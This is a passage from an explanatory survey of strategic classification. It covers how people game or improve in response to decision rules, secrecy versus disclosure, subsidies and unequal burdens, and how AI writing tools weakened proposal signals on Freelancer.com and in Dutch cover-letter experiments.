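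These percentages changed as the researchers revised the paper. In the 2020 version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, the loss from disclosure was 23% for the standard rule and about 8% for the robust one. In the July 2023 version, the figures were 17% and 6%. The robust rule loses less than half as much as the standard one in every version, and that comparison is more dependable than any single percentage.

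The averages also combine characteristics with very different results. For income and intelligence alone, the 2023 version reports that disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 3% and left the robust rule's almost unchanged. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in either characteristic, so a rule based on it has a typical error only about 1.5% lower than paying everyone the same amount. The 3% increase therefore probably eliminated the standard rule's whole advantage over a flat payment.

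The cost model worked better for designing a rule than for forecasting how much disclosure would harm the standard one. It predicted that disclosure would raise the standard rule's error to $7.78, but the measured error was $4.64. For the robust rule it predicted $4.02, close to the measured $4.13. A deployer who relied on the model alone would have greatly overestimated the danger of publishing the standard rule.

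Secrecy worked well in the experiment. When the standard rule was kept secret, its error was $3.78, only slightly above the $3.66 calculated from control weeks. People who knew only the goal often guessed wrong about what the rule rewarded. Across all the complex challenges, 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the opposite direction. With disclosure, 75% went in the rewarded direction. People trying to look like high earners under secrecy seem, if anything, to have made fewer calls and sent more texts, which the rule penalised.

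But the experiment's conditions favoured secrecy. Participants got different goals in different weeks, and only 3% of their phone communication was with one another, so they had little chance to work out a rule together. A real lender's customers can compare notes for years. Since some of them will already have learned the rule, the lender would probably lose less by publishing it than the experiment suggests. The loss could be larger, though, if professional fraudsters are involved, because they stand to gain far more than $4 a week.

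### Whether people best respond

Participants who saw the rule in Kenya could use the sliders to find out what paid best, but most applicants have to judge for themselves how much each feature matters. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) ran a user study in which they explained a model to people and gave them a limited budget for changing its features. Participants tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. The bias grew when the model had more features or more unequal weights. When the weights were similar, some people put a disproportionate share of their effort into whichever feature started lower.

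Such mistakes have different effects on different applicants. Suppose a college gives a test 80% of the weight and an essay 20%, and admits anyone with a combined score of 60. Applicants believe the weights are 60% and 40%, and each makes the smallest change that they think will be enough. The table follows two of them:

| Applicant's starting marks | True score | Score they think they have | True score after their effort | Result |
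|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 40, essay 80 | 48 | 56 | about 52 | Rejected |
| Test 65, essay 30 | 58 | 51 | about 68 | Admitted |

The first applicant thinks a small effort will be enough and falls short. The second needs only two more points but gains almost ten. Others will wrongly think the threshold is out of reach and give up, or wrongly think they have already passed it and do nothing.

Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that a deployer can lose when people game badly. If the applicants who fall short are mostly qualified and those who overshoot are mostly unqualified, the deployer would be better off if people understood the rule perfectly. A deployer who explains a model therefore has a reason to check what people took from the explanation. In the example, telling applicants their true score would correct both mistakes about how far they had to go.

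In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) tried to build such biases into training by replacing the best response with one based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. In their model, people feel losses more strongly than gains, judge results against a personal reference point and overweight small chances of success. If people behave this way, a classifier that assumes perfect rationality can be over-defended, guarding against gaming that never happens, like the 0.75 threshold in the score example when nobody responds. It can also be under-defended if people make larger changes than the training assumed.

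A deployer cannot tell from the theory which of these to prepare for. Loss aversion, for example, can deter people because the effort feels like a loss, or drive them to do too much because rejection feels like one. Lv and colleagues use it to explain both failures. They test their work on synthetic and real-world datasets, and a deployer would still have to measure whether its own applicants tend to do too little or too much.

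Asking a language model might be a cheaper way to predict responses. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, created 1,000 simulated people in each of five settings: hiring, lending, law school admissions, personal income and public assistance. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 how each person should divide their effort among features such as education and working hours, without giving the models the decision rule. They compared the advice with the mathematical best response.

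On average, following the language models' advice raised people's scores about as much as the best response did. In two settings GPT-5's advice raised them more, which is possible because the best response also takes into account the effort required. The advice matched the best response less closely for individuals. The models varied their advice more from person to person and spread effort more evenly across features. GPT-5's average advice was the closest to the theory, and all the models came closer when there were fewer features.

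Xie and colleagues compared language models with a formula and left the comparison with people to future work, so their results do not show that a model can stand in for human respondents. The user study gives a reason to doubt that it can, since people systematically misjudged which features mattered. The simulation is better evidence about people who take a language model's advice. In Kenya, participants who did not know the rule mostly moved the wrong way. Applicants with a capable adviser may do much better, at least when the features are familiar ones such as income and education. Keeping the rule secret would then protect the deployer less.

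### Secret, published or random

The case for secrecy is easiest to see in the score example, where applicants at 0.5 or above are qualified and nobody will raise a score by more than 0.25. If applicants know nothing about the rule and so don't change their scores, a secret threshold of 0.5 makes no mistakes. The published threshold of 0.75 is just as accurate, but qualified applicants who start below it have to spend effort or money raising their scores.

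In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), the legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg reply that disclosure often does not enable gaming. The Kenyan cost estimates support this for some features. People barely changed their average call length even when paid to, so a borrower gains little from learning that a lender looks at it, whereas one who learns that the lender counts texts can act on it the same day. A lender could therefore publish the features that are hard to change and lose little accuracy, and it could estimate how much accuracy it would lose by publishing the rest before deciding. The simple challenges in Kenya revealed which behaviours might matter without revealing the rule. For income and intelligence, the resulting model predicted that disclosure would raise the standard rule's error by 1.2%, and the researchers later measured an increase of 3%.

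Secrecy also does harm when people respond to a wrong guess. Suppose the college in the score example keeps its threshold of 0.75 secret, and applicants believe it is 0.6. Those who start between 0.35 and 0.6 raise their scores to 0.6, and those who start higher do nothing. The college then admits only people who started at 0.75 or above and wrongly rejects 25% of all applicants. If it knew what applicants believed, it could do better with a threshold just above 0.6. It would still wrongly reject the 10% who started between 0.5 and 0.6, because they would have the same score as unqualified applicants who also moved to 0.6.

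In 2021, Ghalme and colleagues studied people who have to learn a hidden rule from others' results. They call this kind of loss the "price of opacity", meaning the extra error a deployer suffers by hiding a classifier instead of publishing it. In the example, the extra error is 10 percentage points even when the college knows what applicants believe. When people do not respond at all, hiding the rule does not reduce accuracy and saves them effort. Whether hiding the rule helps therefore depends on what people do when they don't know it, which a deployer can find out by asking applicants what they think the rule is.

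People often guess how a classifier works from past decisions, such as last year's admission cutoffs. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a deployer who changes its classifier as it learns, while applicants respond to a weighted average of its earlier classifiers. A memory factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how quickly the weight on older classifiers shrinks. They prove that, in the worst case, hiding the current classifier can multiply the deployer's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is a factor of ten when γ is 0.9. After the deployer corrects a mistake, people keep responding to the old classifier for many rounds, so the behavior it observes does not yet reflect the correction.

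In other cases, mistakes increase with the number of starting points from which people can reach the same features. If 20 kinds of applicant can all make themselves look like one another, the deployer cannot tell from the final features which kind it has misjudged. Under the usual assumptions, people who cannot get accepted keep their original features, and the deployer can learn from that. People who are guessing at the rule may change their features anyway, so the deployer loses that information.

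These results assume that some available classifier would make no mistakes once people responded to it. A deployer who knew that classifier and never changed it would do equally well under secrecy, because past decisions would be an accurate guide. The harm comes from hiding a rule while revising it, as many companies do when they combine secrecy with periodic retraining. The results also concern the worst case and deployers who do not randomise.

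A deployer can randomise by drawing a classifier at random from a set, and either announce the result before people respond or tell them only the odds of each being chosen. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* cites a 2023 proof by Ahmadi and colleagues that announcing the result is better. If people know only the odds, the deployer may keep making avoidable mistakes at a steady rate however long it learns, whereas that rate can fall towards zero if it announces each draw.

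The same paper gives an algorithm that uses randomness to see people's unaltered features. In most rounds, the deployer picks at random from the candidate rules it has not yet eliminated. In the others, it accepts whoever applies, so nobody has a reason to change their features. When it learns whether the person was qualified, it can eliminate every rule that would have misjudged them.

In the earlier case of 1,000 candidate rules and five possible changes per person, the randomised method makes about 26 mistakes over 100 rounds, compared with roughly 35 without randomising. The advantage disappears after roughly 170 rounds, and the paper proves that over long periods no randomised method can beat the worst-case limit that applies without randomness.

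If none of the candidate rules is perfect, randomising can help for longer. The paper gives a method whose regret grows no faster than it would if nobody gamed, though it assumes the deployer knows which changes people can make. To achieve this, it sometimes has to use rules that are not among the candidates, such as one that accepts everyone.

The first algorithm would be expensive for a lender. Over 100 rounds, it accepts everyone about a quarter of the time, and accepting an unqualified borrower may cost far more than rejecting a qualified one. Choosing rules at random also means that two identical applicants can get different decisions on the same day.

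Randomness that people cannot see in advance might also discourage gaming. Björkegren and colleagues point out in the 2023 version of the Kenya paper that people who dislike risk will put less effort into gaming if they are unsure it will work, so a deployer could keep the rule vague or vary it unpredictably. Their experiment did not test this, and their linear model assumes that people do not mind risk. They also note that deliberate uncertainty defeats a main purpose of disclosure, letting people know how a decision about them is made.

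## Telling gaming from real improvement, and who pays

In Hardt and colleagues' game, every response counts as gaming, so a deployer who designs for it may discourage borrowers from paying off debts or students from studying. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, point out that if people cannot influence a rule's decisions, the rule gives them no reason to improve.

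A causal diagram, which draws an arrow from each cause to its effect, makes the difference clear. For a school exam it has two paths:

- studying → ability → test score
- test tricks → test score

A student who studies and a student who memorises tricks can get the same score, but only the first becomes more able. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) say that a rule encourages improvement if people's average quality is higher after they respond to it than before, and that it encourages gaming otherwise. Because this definition uses an average, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even if most people respond with tricks, provided that enough others improve.

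### When a grading rule makes studying pay

Kleinberg and Raghavan ask when a teacher can get students to study by choosing how to weight their marks. The teacher sees a test score and a homework score, but not how students spent their time. Suppose each hour earns the following marks:

| Activity | Test | Homework |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 |
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 |

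In a simple example, an hour of studying adds 2 points to both a student's test score and homework score. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score alone. If the test decides the whole grade, students will cheat. But if each score counts for half, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Studying is the best choice for any weight on the test between one third and two thirds.

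The teacher can find such weights whenever

s_T / c_T + s_W / c_W ≥ 1

Here s_T and s_W are the marks an hour of studying adds to the test and the homework, c_T is what an hour of cheating adds to the test, and c_W is what an hour of copying adds to the homework. In the table the sum is 4/3. If studying added only 1 mark to each score, the sum would be 2/3. A student could then replace an hour of studying with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same marks and have 20 minutes left over, so no grading rule that rewards higher marks could make studying worthwhile.

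The general result covers any number of activities and features. If some rule that rewards higher feature values can induce a particular division of effort, then a weighted sum of the features can too, and Kleinberg and Raghavan give an efficient algorithm for finding the weights. A second assessment can therefore help even if it is as easy to game as the first, as long as real effort raises both. In their other example, a restaurant could buy fake reviews or pay people to check in on a review site, but serving better food would both improve its reviews and bring in more visitors.

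The model assumes that students calculate correctly and always want a higher grade. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends it to people who only want to pass, and who may not fully understand the rule or what their effort will achieve. Misunderstanding is not always harmful. A student who underestimates the weight of the most important feature, as people did in the user study by Ebrahimi and colleagues, might see weights of 80% and 20% as 60% and 40%, and so study when cheating would have worked better.

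### Why past data are not enough

The teacher also has to know which activities raise ability, and records of past students may not show this. Miller and colleagues describe a software company that notices that good engineers contribute more to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, or good engineers may simply like to contribute. Either could produce the same data, but rewarding contributions improves applicants' skills only if the first is true.

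Miller and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable. A method that could always find a rule that encourages improvement, or correctly report that none exists, could also determine which of two directly causally linked features causes the other. It would search for a rule that raises the second feature when people can change only the first. If it finds one, the first feature causes the second, and if none exists, the second causes the first. Repeating this for every linked pair would reveal the direction of every arrow in the causal diagram, which generally cannot be determined from observational data.

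The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise its effect on average, which holds in many standard models but not all. It also covers only methods that work every time, so a deployer could still get a single case right by luck. In practice, a deployer who wants to encourage improvement needs an experiment or reliable outside knowledge. Common sense can mislead. For example, Miller and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Gubler and colleagues as evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality does not raise productivity.

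### Should a model use only causal features?

Features that are effects of a person's quality can still encourage real improvement. Both of the teacher's scores in the classroom example are effects, and the right weights on them get students to study. A school that used only causal features, meaning those that change a person's quality when they change, would have to abolish exams, because a test score is an effect of ability. It would have to reward hours of study instead, which it cannot observe.

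Miller and colleagues show the same thing with a small model:

- X is a causal feature.
- Quality Y is X plus random variation.
- Z is a non-causal feature, equal to Y plus random noise.

A rule that uses only Z can still raise quality if changing X and Z together is easier than changing Z alone, as when studying is the easiest way to get a better score. If changing Z alone is easier, people leave X as it is and quality does not rise.

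The model also shows what the shortcut can cost in accuracy. If X and both random parts have a variance of 1, the best possible predictions of Y have these average squared errors before anyone responds:

| Features used | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| X only | 1 |
| Z only | 0.67 |
| X and Z | 0.5 |

Dropping Z doubles the error. If the deployer keeps Z and everyone games it by the same amount, the deployer can subtract that amount and predict just as accurately as before. If people game it unevenly and the variance of Z's noise rises from 1 to 4, the best prediction from both features has an error of 0.8, which is still better than using X alone. In a real application, how much the error rises when gameable features are dropped depends on how well the causal features predict the outcome by themselves. In the Kenyan researchers' simulations, leaving out every easily changed feature could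 also make predictions worse.

People can also fake a causal feature. Income affects whether someone can repay a loan, but a bank may see only the income they declare. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) therefore models the real and reported values separately. For each feature, a deployer should ask what would be the easiest way to raise the recorded value, and whether that would also raise quality.

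### Paying people to improve

When no grading rule can make studying worthwhile, the deployer can try to make studying cheaper. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Strategic Classification and Regression Problems*, study a deployer who announces a decision rule together with a discount on improvement, such as cheaper tutoring. In their model, people put all their effort into whatever raises their score most for its cost. The smallest discount that makes improvement as attractive as gaming is

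discount = c_I − c_G × (r_I / r_G)

Here c_I and c_G are the costs of a unit of improvement and a unit of gaming, and r_I and r_G are how much each unit raises the score. In the classroom where studying adds only 1 mark to each piece of work, an hour of studying adds 1 to an evenly weighted grade and an hour of cheating adds 1.5. The discount must then cover a third of the cost of studying. Jin and colleagues assume that people who find improving and gaming equally attractive choose to improve.

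The deployer must know these costs and effects and be able to discount improvement without also discounting gaming. A college that pays for tutoring gains little if the tutors teach exam tricks. The deployer's gain in accuracy must also exceed what it spends. Finding the best discount is NP-hard in general, but Jin and colleagues give a fast method for finding a worthwhile one when the chance of being qualified rises slowly at low scores and faster near the threshold. They note that credit scores often follow this pattern. In that case, the deployer does best by subsidising people already close to the threshold, because the same improvement there produces more qualified people.

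This selectiveness can leave some groups behind. Jin and colleagues prove that if two groups start out alike but one faces higher costs, a self-interested deployer will choose a subsidy that widens the gap in how much they improve. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) finds that large enough subsidies narrow the gaps between groups, because a subsidy that covers nearly the full price leaves everyone with almost no costs. The results are compatible because a self-interested deployer has no reason to pay that much. Jin and colleagues suggest that a government could run the subsidy to promote fairness and charge the deployer for the gain in accuracy.

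A deployer can also encourage improvement by offering recourse, which means telling rejected applicants what they could change to be accepted. Couto and colleagues simulate lenders and borrowers who gradually adopt whatever works best. Without recourse or better detection of gaming, lenders tend to become strict, and good borrowers have to do more to meet the higher standard. With recourse, many more of the weaker borrowers improve. In one version, behavior cycles as lenders relax, borrowers fake more, lenders tighten again, and borrowers return to improving.

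### The same threshold for people with different costs

In the earlier score example, raising a score by d costs everyone 4d, and a threshold of 0.75 makes no mistakes. Now suppose that half the applicants belong to group A, with that same cost, and half to group B, who have the same spread of scores but a cost of 8d. Members of B will raise their scores by at most 0.125, so a threshold of 0.75 rejects the qualified members who start between 0.5 and 0.625, a quarter of all qualified members of B.

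A lower threshold accepts more of them, but also lets in unqualified members of A:

| Threshold | Share of A wrongly accepted | Share of B wrongly rejected | Mistakes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 12.5% | 0% | 6.25% |
| 0.7 | 5% | 7.5% | 6.25% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 12.5% | 6.25% |

Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan (2018) prove a much more general version of this result in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*. If the deployer must use one rule for everyone, any rule worth considering wrongly accepts only people with low costs and wrongly rejects only people with high costs, even if the deployer knows everyone's costs. In the example, a deployer that considers both kinds of mistake equally bad has no reason to prefer one of these thresholds over another. A lender that loses more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one will choose 0.75, so every mistake will fall on group B.

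A twofold difference in costs is plausible, since the Kenyan experiment found one between individuals, though it did not compare social groups. Hu and colleagues add that the same price can be a heavier burden for a poorer family. A £200 exam course then acts as a higher cost for that family, even if every family pays the same.

Counting mistakes leaves out what accepted people had to pay. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this with social burden:

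social burden = average, over qualified people, of the lowest cost of getting accepted

The burden figure includes people who would give up because the cost is too high. In the example, a threshold of 0.625 puts a burden of about 0.06 on group A and 0.13 on group B. At 0.75 the burdens are 0.25 and 0.5, so the gap between the groups is four times as wide.

Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds whenever features that indicate a higher chance of being qualified cost more to reach. Any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the ordinary rule also imposes a higher social burden, and the most accurate rule imposes the highest burden of any rule worth considering. If one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's, raising the threshold also widens the gap between the groups' burdens. Under mild conditions on the costs, the gap also widens when both groups face the same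 costs but the qualified members of one group tend to have lower scores.

They found such a difference in a sample of 301,536 American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. They then assumed a fixed cost for each extra point. Whatever cost they chose, the gap in burden grew as the threshold rose, and it grew faster when they assumed higher costs for black borrowers. The difference in scores comes from the data, but the size of the gap in burden depends on the assumed costs.

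Milli and colleagues conclude that deployers should often choose a threshold between the ordinary one and the most accurate one. A university might drop a test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars if it adds little accuracy. A deployer could also start with a low threshold and raise it only as people learn to game the rule, which would avoid burdening qualified applicants while there is little gaming to prevent. Milli and colleagues accept that a high burden may be justified if the rule leads unqualified people to improve.

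### A subsidy that helps only the deployer

Paying part of group B's costs can leave some of its members worse off and none better off. Suppose the deployer uses a threshold of 0.625, which already accepts every qualified member of B. It then offers to pay half of B's costs, so that both groups face 4d, and raises the threshold to 0.75. The deployer no longer makes any mistakes, but a member of B who starts at 0.6 now pays 0.6 to get in instead of 0.2, and one who starts at 0.7 pays 0.2 instead of nothing. In group A, qualified people also pay more, and the unqualified people who used to get in are rejected.

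If the threshold had been 0.75 from the start, the same subsidy would have helped B. Its members between 0.5 and 0.625 would now get in, and those who were already paying to get in would pay half as much. The subsidy does harm when the deployer responds to it by raising the threshold.

Hu and colleagues prove that a deployer can have good reason to do this. In their example, the deployer chooses the subsidy and the threshold together to minimise its own losses. It pays about 44% of B's costs and raises the threshold from 0.398 to 0.546. Some qualified members of B who used to get in are now rejected, and the rest pay more. The cost to someone who starts at 0.35, for example, rises from about 0.47 to 0.99. No applicant in either group gains. Hu and colleagues find similar cases when costs rise in proportion to the change in score, and even when the deployer counts rejecting a qualified person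 as twice as bad as accepting an unqualified one.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a deployer can prevent this by not changing how it makes decisions about people when it introduces a subsidy. That protects applicants but may make the deployer's decisions less accurate. With the threshold held at 0.625, the subsidy in the first example would also let in members of B who start between 0.375 and 0.5, and mistakes would double to 12.5%. Mistakes rise because the subsidy pays for gaming. If it paid for real improvement, some of those extra people would be qualified by the time they got in.

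### Fairness rules and evidence from people

Deployers often try to protect disadvantaged groups by adding a fairness constraint, such as equal acceptance rates or equal true positive rates (the share of qualified people the model accepts). *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that equal true positive rates do not guarantee similar burdens. A lender might reject 10% of the qualified people in each of two groups, but the rejected people in one group might need to spend £50 to fix their applications and those in the other £500.

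Gaming can also reverse a fairness constraint's effect. Suppose a college moves weight from test scores to volunteering because past applicants from rich and poor families volunteered equally often. If rich families can more easily afford unpaid placements, their children may soon volunteer more, and the admissions gap could end up wider than before. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that such reversals can happen when people know the constraint. But the paper also proves that, in its model, hiding the constraint leads to fewer qualified people getting in and to people spending more on changing their features.

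As a compromise, Lv and colleagues propose publishing a list of possible constraints without revealing which one is in use. On synthetic and real-world datasets, this produced smaller gaps between groups and accepted more qualified people than either full disclosure or secrecy. But it relies on people applying repeatedly and learning from the results, which few college applicants can do. They also prove that people's beliefs converge on the true constraint, at which point it is effectively public and the original problem could return.

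Most of the evidence on improvement, subsidies and unequal burdens comes from proofs and simulations. The Kenyan experiment tested a rule on people, but it measured gaming, because making more calls for a week does not raise anyone's income or intelligence. Milli and colleagues cite some real-world evidence of unequal burdens from university tenure policies. Many universities let new parents of either sex stop the tenure clock for a year, giving them longer to qualify for a permanent post. Antecol, Bedard and Stearns found that these policies widened the gap between the shares of men and women who got tenure. The suggested explanation is that women still did more of the childcare, so men could get more research done in the extra year.

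## What happens to a market when a signal becomes cheap to fake

When some people find a rule easier to meet for reasons unrelated to ability, the rule favours them. But ability can also make a rule easier to meet. A programmer who understands a job can explain in two minutes how to do it, and one who doesn't will struggle. Economists call such an action a signal. Other people can observe it, and it reveals ability because it takes able people less effort or money than others. Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973, with education as the main example. In its simplest version, the signal doesn't make anyone better at the work. It helps the employer only because weak workers would need too much effort or money to copy it.

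### A signal with two kinds of worker

Suppose half the freelancers applying for coding jobs are strong and do work worth £200, and half are weak and do work worth £100. Without a signal, employers can't tell the two groups apart, so competition makes them pay everyone the work's average value, £150.

In a simple example, applicants can tailor their proposals to the job, and each point of tailoring costs a strong worker £10 of time and a weak one £25. If employers pay £200 to workers whose proposals have at least four points and £100 to the rest, a strong worker spends £40 to earn an extra £100. A weak worker would have to spend £100 to earn the same extra £100, so has no reason to do it. Employers are then right to assume that good proposals come from strong workers.

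A writing tool changes the result by changing the costs:

| | Cost per point, strong worker | Cost per point, weak worker | Points needed to stand out | Strong worker spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | £10 | £25 | 4 | £40 |
| Tool that mainly helps weak workers | £8 | £10 | 10 | £80 |
| Tool that makes writing free | £0 | £0 | No number is enough | £0 |

In the second case each point costs less, but strong workers spend twice as much because weak workers can now afford to copy any score below ten points. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) finds the same effect in a model of companies that sell writing help. This help can leave society worse off even when employers still identify every strong worker.

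When writing a proposal takes no effort, everyone can reach any number of points, so employers learn nothing from a good proposal and pay returns to £150. Nothing is wasted in this example, because everyone gets work anyway. The harm arises when an employer has to choose one applicant from many, and its size depends on who gets the job once proposals no longer help employers tell applicants apart.

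### What tailoring was worth on Freelancer.com

On Freelancer.com, an online marketplace, employers post short jobs and freelancers reply with a bid (their price) and a written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs and the 2.7 million applications for them. The jobs were posted between January 2021 and July 2024 and had budgets of $30 to $250.

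To measure tailoring, the researchers had a language model score each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine criteria. Five concerned the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal. The other four covered skills, experience, English and tone. The job-specific criteria counted double, and a proposal scored zero on them if it was nearly identical to another by the same worker. Total scores ran from 0 to 18.

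Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of winning the job as much as lowering the bid by $25.67. Workers spent less than a minute and a half on average reading a job post and replying, but those who spent longer scored higher on tailoring. Among workers who won jobs, each extra point was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing with a five-star rating.

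For jobs posted after late March 2024, the same comparison gives $14.85. Galdin and Silbert describe the signal as having collapsed, which is accurate in that a higher score no longer predicted better ratings. But employers were still paying nearly 60% of the old premium. They may have been slow to adjust, or tailoring may still reveal something that ratings miss.

Proposal scores varied more than they had before ChatGPT, and proposals written with the platform's own AI tool averaged 11.9, compared with 5.2 for all proposals in the earlier period. The link between effort and score had also changed. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower. Time spent predicted good ratings almost as well as it used to, but employers can't see it. The platform can, but if it began ranking workers by time spent, they could inflate that time by leaving the page open.

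### The simulated market without signals

These comparisons don't show whether employers now hire weaker workers, because nobody observes ability directly. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a structural model, which uses people's choices to infer the motives behind them. In the model, each worker chooses a bid b and an effort e to maximise

P(b, e) × (b − c) − e² / (2 exp(a))

P is the chance of winning the job, c is the least the worker would accept for doing it, and a is the worker's ability. The last term is the cost of writing the proposal, which is lower for more able workers, as in Spence's theory. Effort produces a noisy tailoring score, which employers weigh against the bid and the worker's record.

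The researchers first used the pre-ChatGPT data to estimate how bids and effort affected the chance of winning. They then solved for the c and a that would make each worker's actual choices the best ones. Finally, they estimated how much employers would pay for the ability they inferred from a score. Employers valued one standard deviation of ability at about $52, and the correlation between ability and tailoring was 0.55.

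They then simulated the same market without the signal, leaving everything else unchanged. Employers in the simulation hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Abler workers tend to want more money, so they are hired less often when price matters more. Employers can't learn much about ability from workers' records either, because country, reputation and time of arrival explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.

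In the simulation, employers get weaker workers but pay about 5% less. Their overall gain from hiring rises by less than 1%, while workers' overall gain falls by 4%. An employer that tracks only its own costs and benefits might not notice a problem.

These figures are all simulated and depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The model treats willingness to spend time on proposals as ability, so workers with plenty of free time could appear more able than they are. It also implies that more than a quarter of workers would pay to be hired, which Galdin and Silbert attribute to the model leaving out the value of building a reputation. The simulation removes the signal entirely, whereas the premium employers actually paid fell by about two fifths.

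### The platform's writing tool and the Dutch experiments

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the platform's tool itself, using 5.5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs in 2023. The tool, launched in April, writes a proposal in one click. Only workers on certain paid plans had it, and employers couldn't see who used it. The researchers compared how results changed for workers with and without access, and measured tailoring by how many keywords a proposal shared with the job post.

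Using the tool raised the chance of a callback, meaning a private chat with the employer, by 3.6 percentage points from a base of 7%. The statistical evidence is fairly weak, and the gain faded after two months. The effect on job offers was too uncertain to determine.

Across the market, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51%, and the link between tailoring and offers by 79%. These figures are per unit of keyword overlap. Because keyword overlap also became more variable, the fall per standard deviation would be smaller. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the effect of a one-point increase fell by almost two thirds, while the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase fell by 42%.

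Only 17% of proposals came from the tool, although some workers will have used ChatGPT instead. A signal can lose much of its value while most people still send it honestly, because employers who can't tell which proposals had help have to discount all the polished ones. In the model by Cui and colleagues, workers without the tool lose out even though their writing hasn't changed.

*Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, accepted by the Journal of Labor Economics in February 2026) reports two field experiments on cover letters. In the first, 137 students at two Dutch universities had an hour to write a letter to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT and received a short guide to prompting. Recruiters from the companies graded the letters without knowing about the experiment.

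ChatGPT improved the letters by 0.22 standard deviations on average, which was significant only at the 10% level, and it helped the weakest letters most. It didn't measurably improve the students' chances of an interview, though with so few students the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The gains came in the opening and closing paragraphs, while recruiters' decisions depended mainly on clarity and on the section about motivation. ChatGPT cut language errors by more than a third but used longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

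In the second experiment, 401 recruiters graded a selection of the same letters. Those asked to say which letters had AI help were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Recruiters who were told which letters had AI help gave higher marks to the best unassisted letters and were more willing to interview their writers, but didn't mark down the assisted ones.

Cui and colleagues and Abbas Nejad and colleagues found that AI helps weak writers more, which narrows the differences that made writing informative. They disagree about whether it helps an applicant get noticed. In the first study, Freelancer.com employers responded to keyword-rich proposals for a couple of months. In the second, Dutch recruiters wanted convincing reasons for applying, which ChatGPT 3.5, a free model in spring 2024, was bad at supplying. Today's models may well do better.

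Employers can fill about as many jobs as before while choosing worse workers, so the two Freelancer.com studies do not necessarily conflict on hiring. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that employers filled or that workers completed, but they did not measure the ability of the people hired. Galdin and Silbert's simulation also predicts almost no change in hiring, from 40.9% of jobs filled to 40.2%. The Dutch researchers estimate from their own simulation that the value of matches between graduates and firms falls by up to 0.8%.

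### Screening models trained on older applications

A hiring model trained on Freelancer.com data from before ChatGPT would learn that tailored proposals predict good work. The average proposal written with the platform's AI tool scores 6.7 points higher on tailoring than the average proposal from that earlier period. For each point, the model would add 1.7 percentage points to the worker's predicted chance of a five-star rating, or about 12 percentage points in total, even though the higher score no longer predicts anything. Testing the model on other applications from before ChatGPT would not reveal the mistake.

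A model can fail even if nobody is trying to game it. Applicants adopted writing tools to impress human readers, and the tools reduced the effort needed to tailor a proposal. Even careful measurements of how hard it is to manipulate a signal, like those from Kenya, can go out of date when a new product comes out. For a related reason, Galdin and Silbert chose not to train their scoring method on past hiring results, because the link between wording and success depended on how people behaved in that market.

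Replacing the old model with a general-purpose AI reader creates a different problem. When Abbas Nejad and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the students' letters, it gave higher scores to the ones it had helped write, even though it wasn't told which those were. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a similar preference that doesn't depend on the candidate's quality. Letters can benefit from this preference without containing hidden text aimed at the AI reader. An employer can check for the bias by having several models write letters from the same CV and comparing the scores.

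A screening model may sometimes do best to give written material almost no weight. In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) study an employer who sees each applicant's credentials and work history but must rely on a written report for other qualities. They prove that as people with the same record differ more in how easily they can polish a report, the best rule approaches one that uses the record alone. The best rule is defined by weighing the value of the hires against what applicants put into their reports. The proof assumes that, among people with the same record, skill at polishing is unrelated to skill at the job.

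Freelancer.com workers who tried the tool varied widely in how much they used it, with 39% using it for less than a tenth of their later applications and 17% for more than nine tenths. But records would be a poor substitute on that platform if Galdin and Silbert are right that they reveal so little about ability.

Qian and Yu propose a two-track compromise. Applicants with strong records get in without writing anything, and some of those just below the cutoff can qualify by writing a demanding report. When differences in polishing skill are large, this captures nearly all the benefit that reports can still provide and spares many people pointless work. Applicants do the work of writing cover letters, so an employer has little reason to stop asking for them even after they no longer affect whom it hires.

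### What employers use instead

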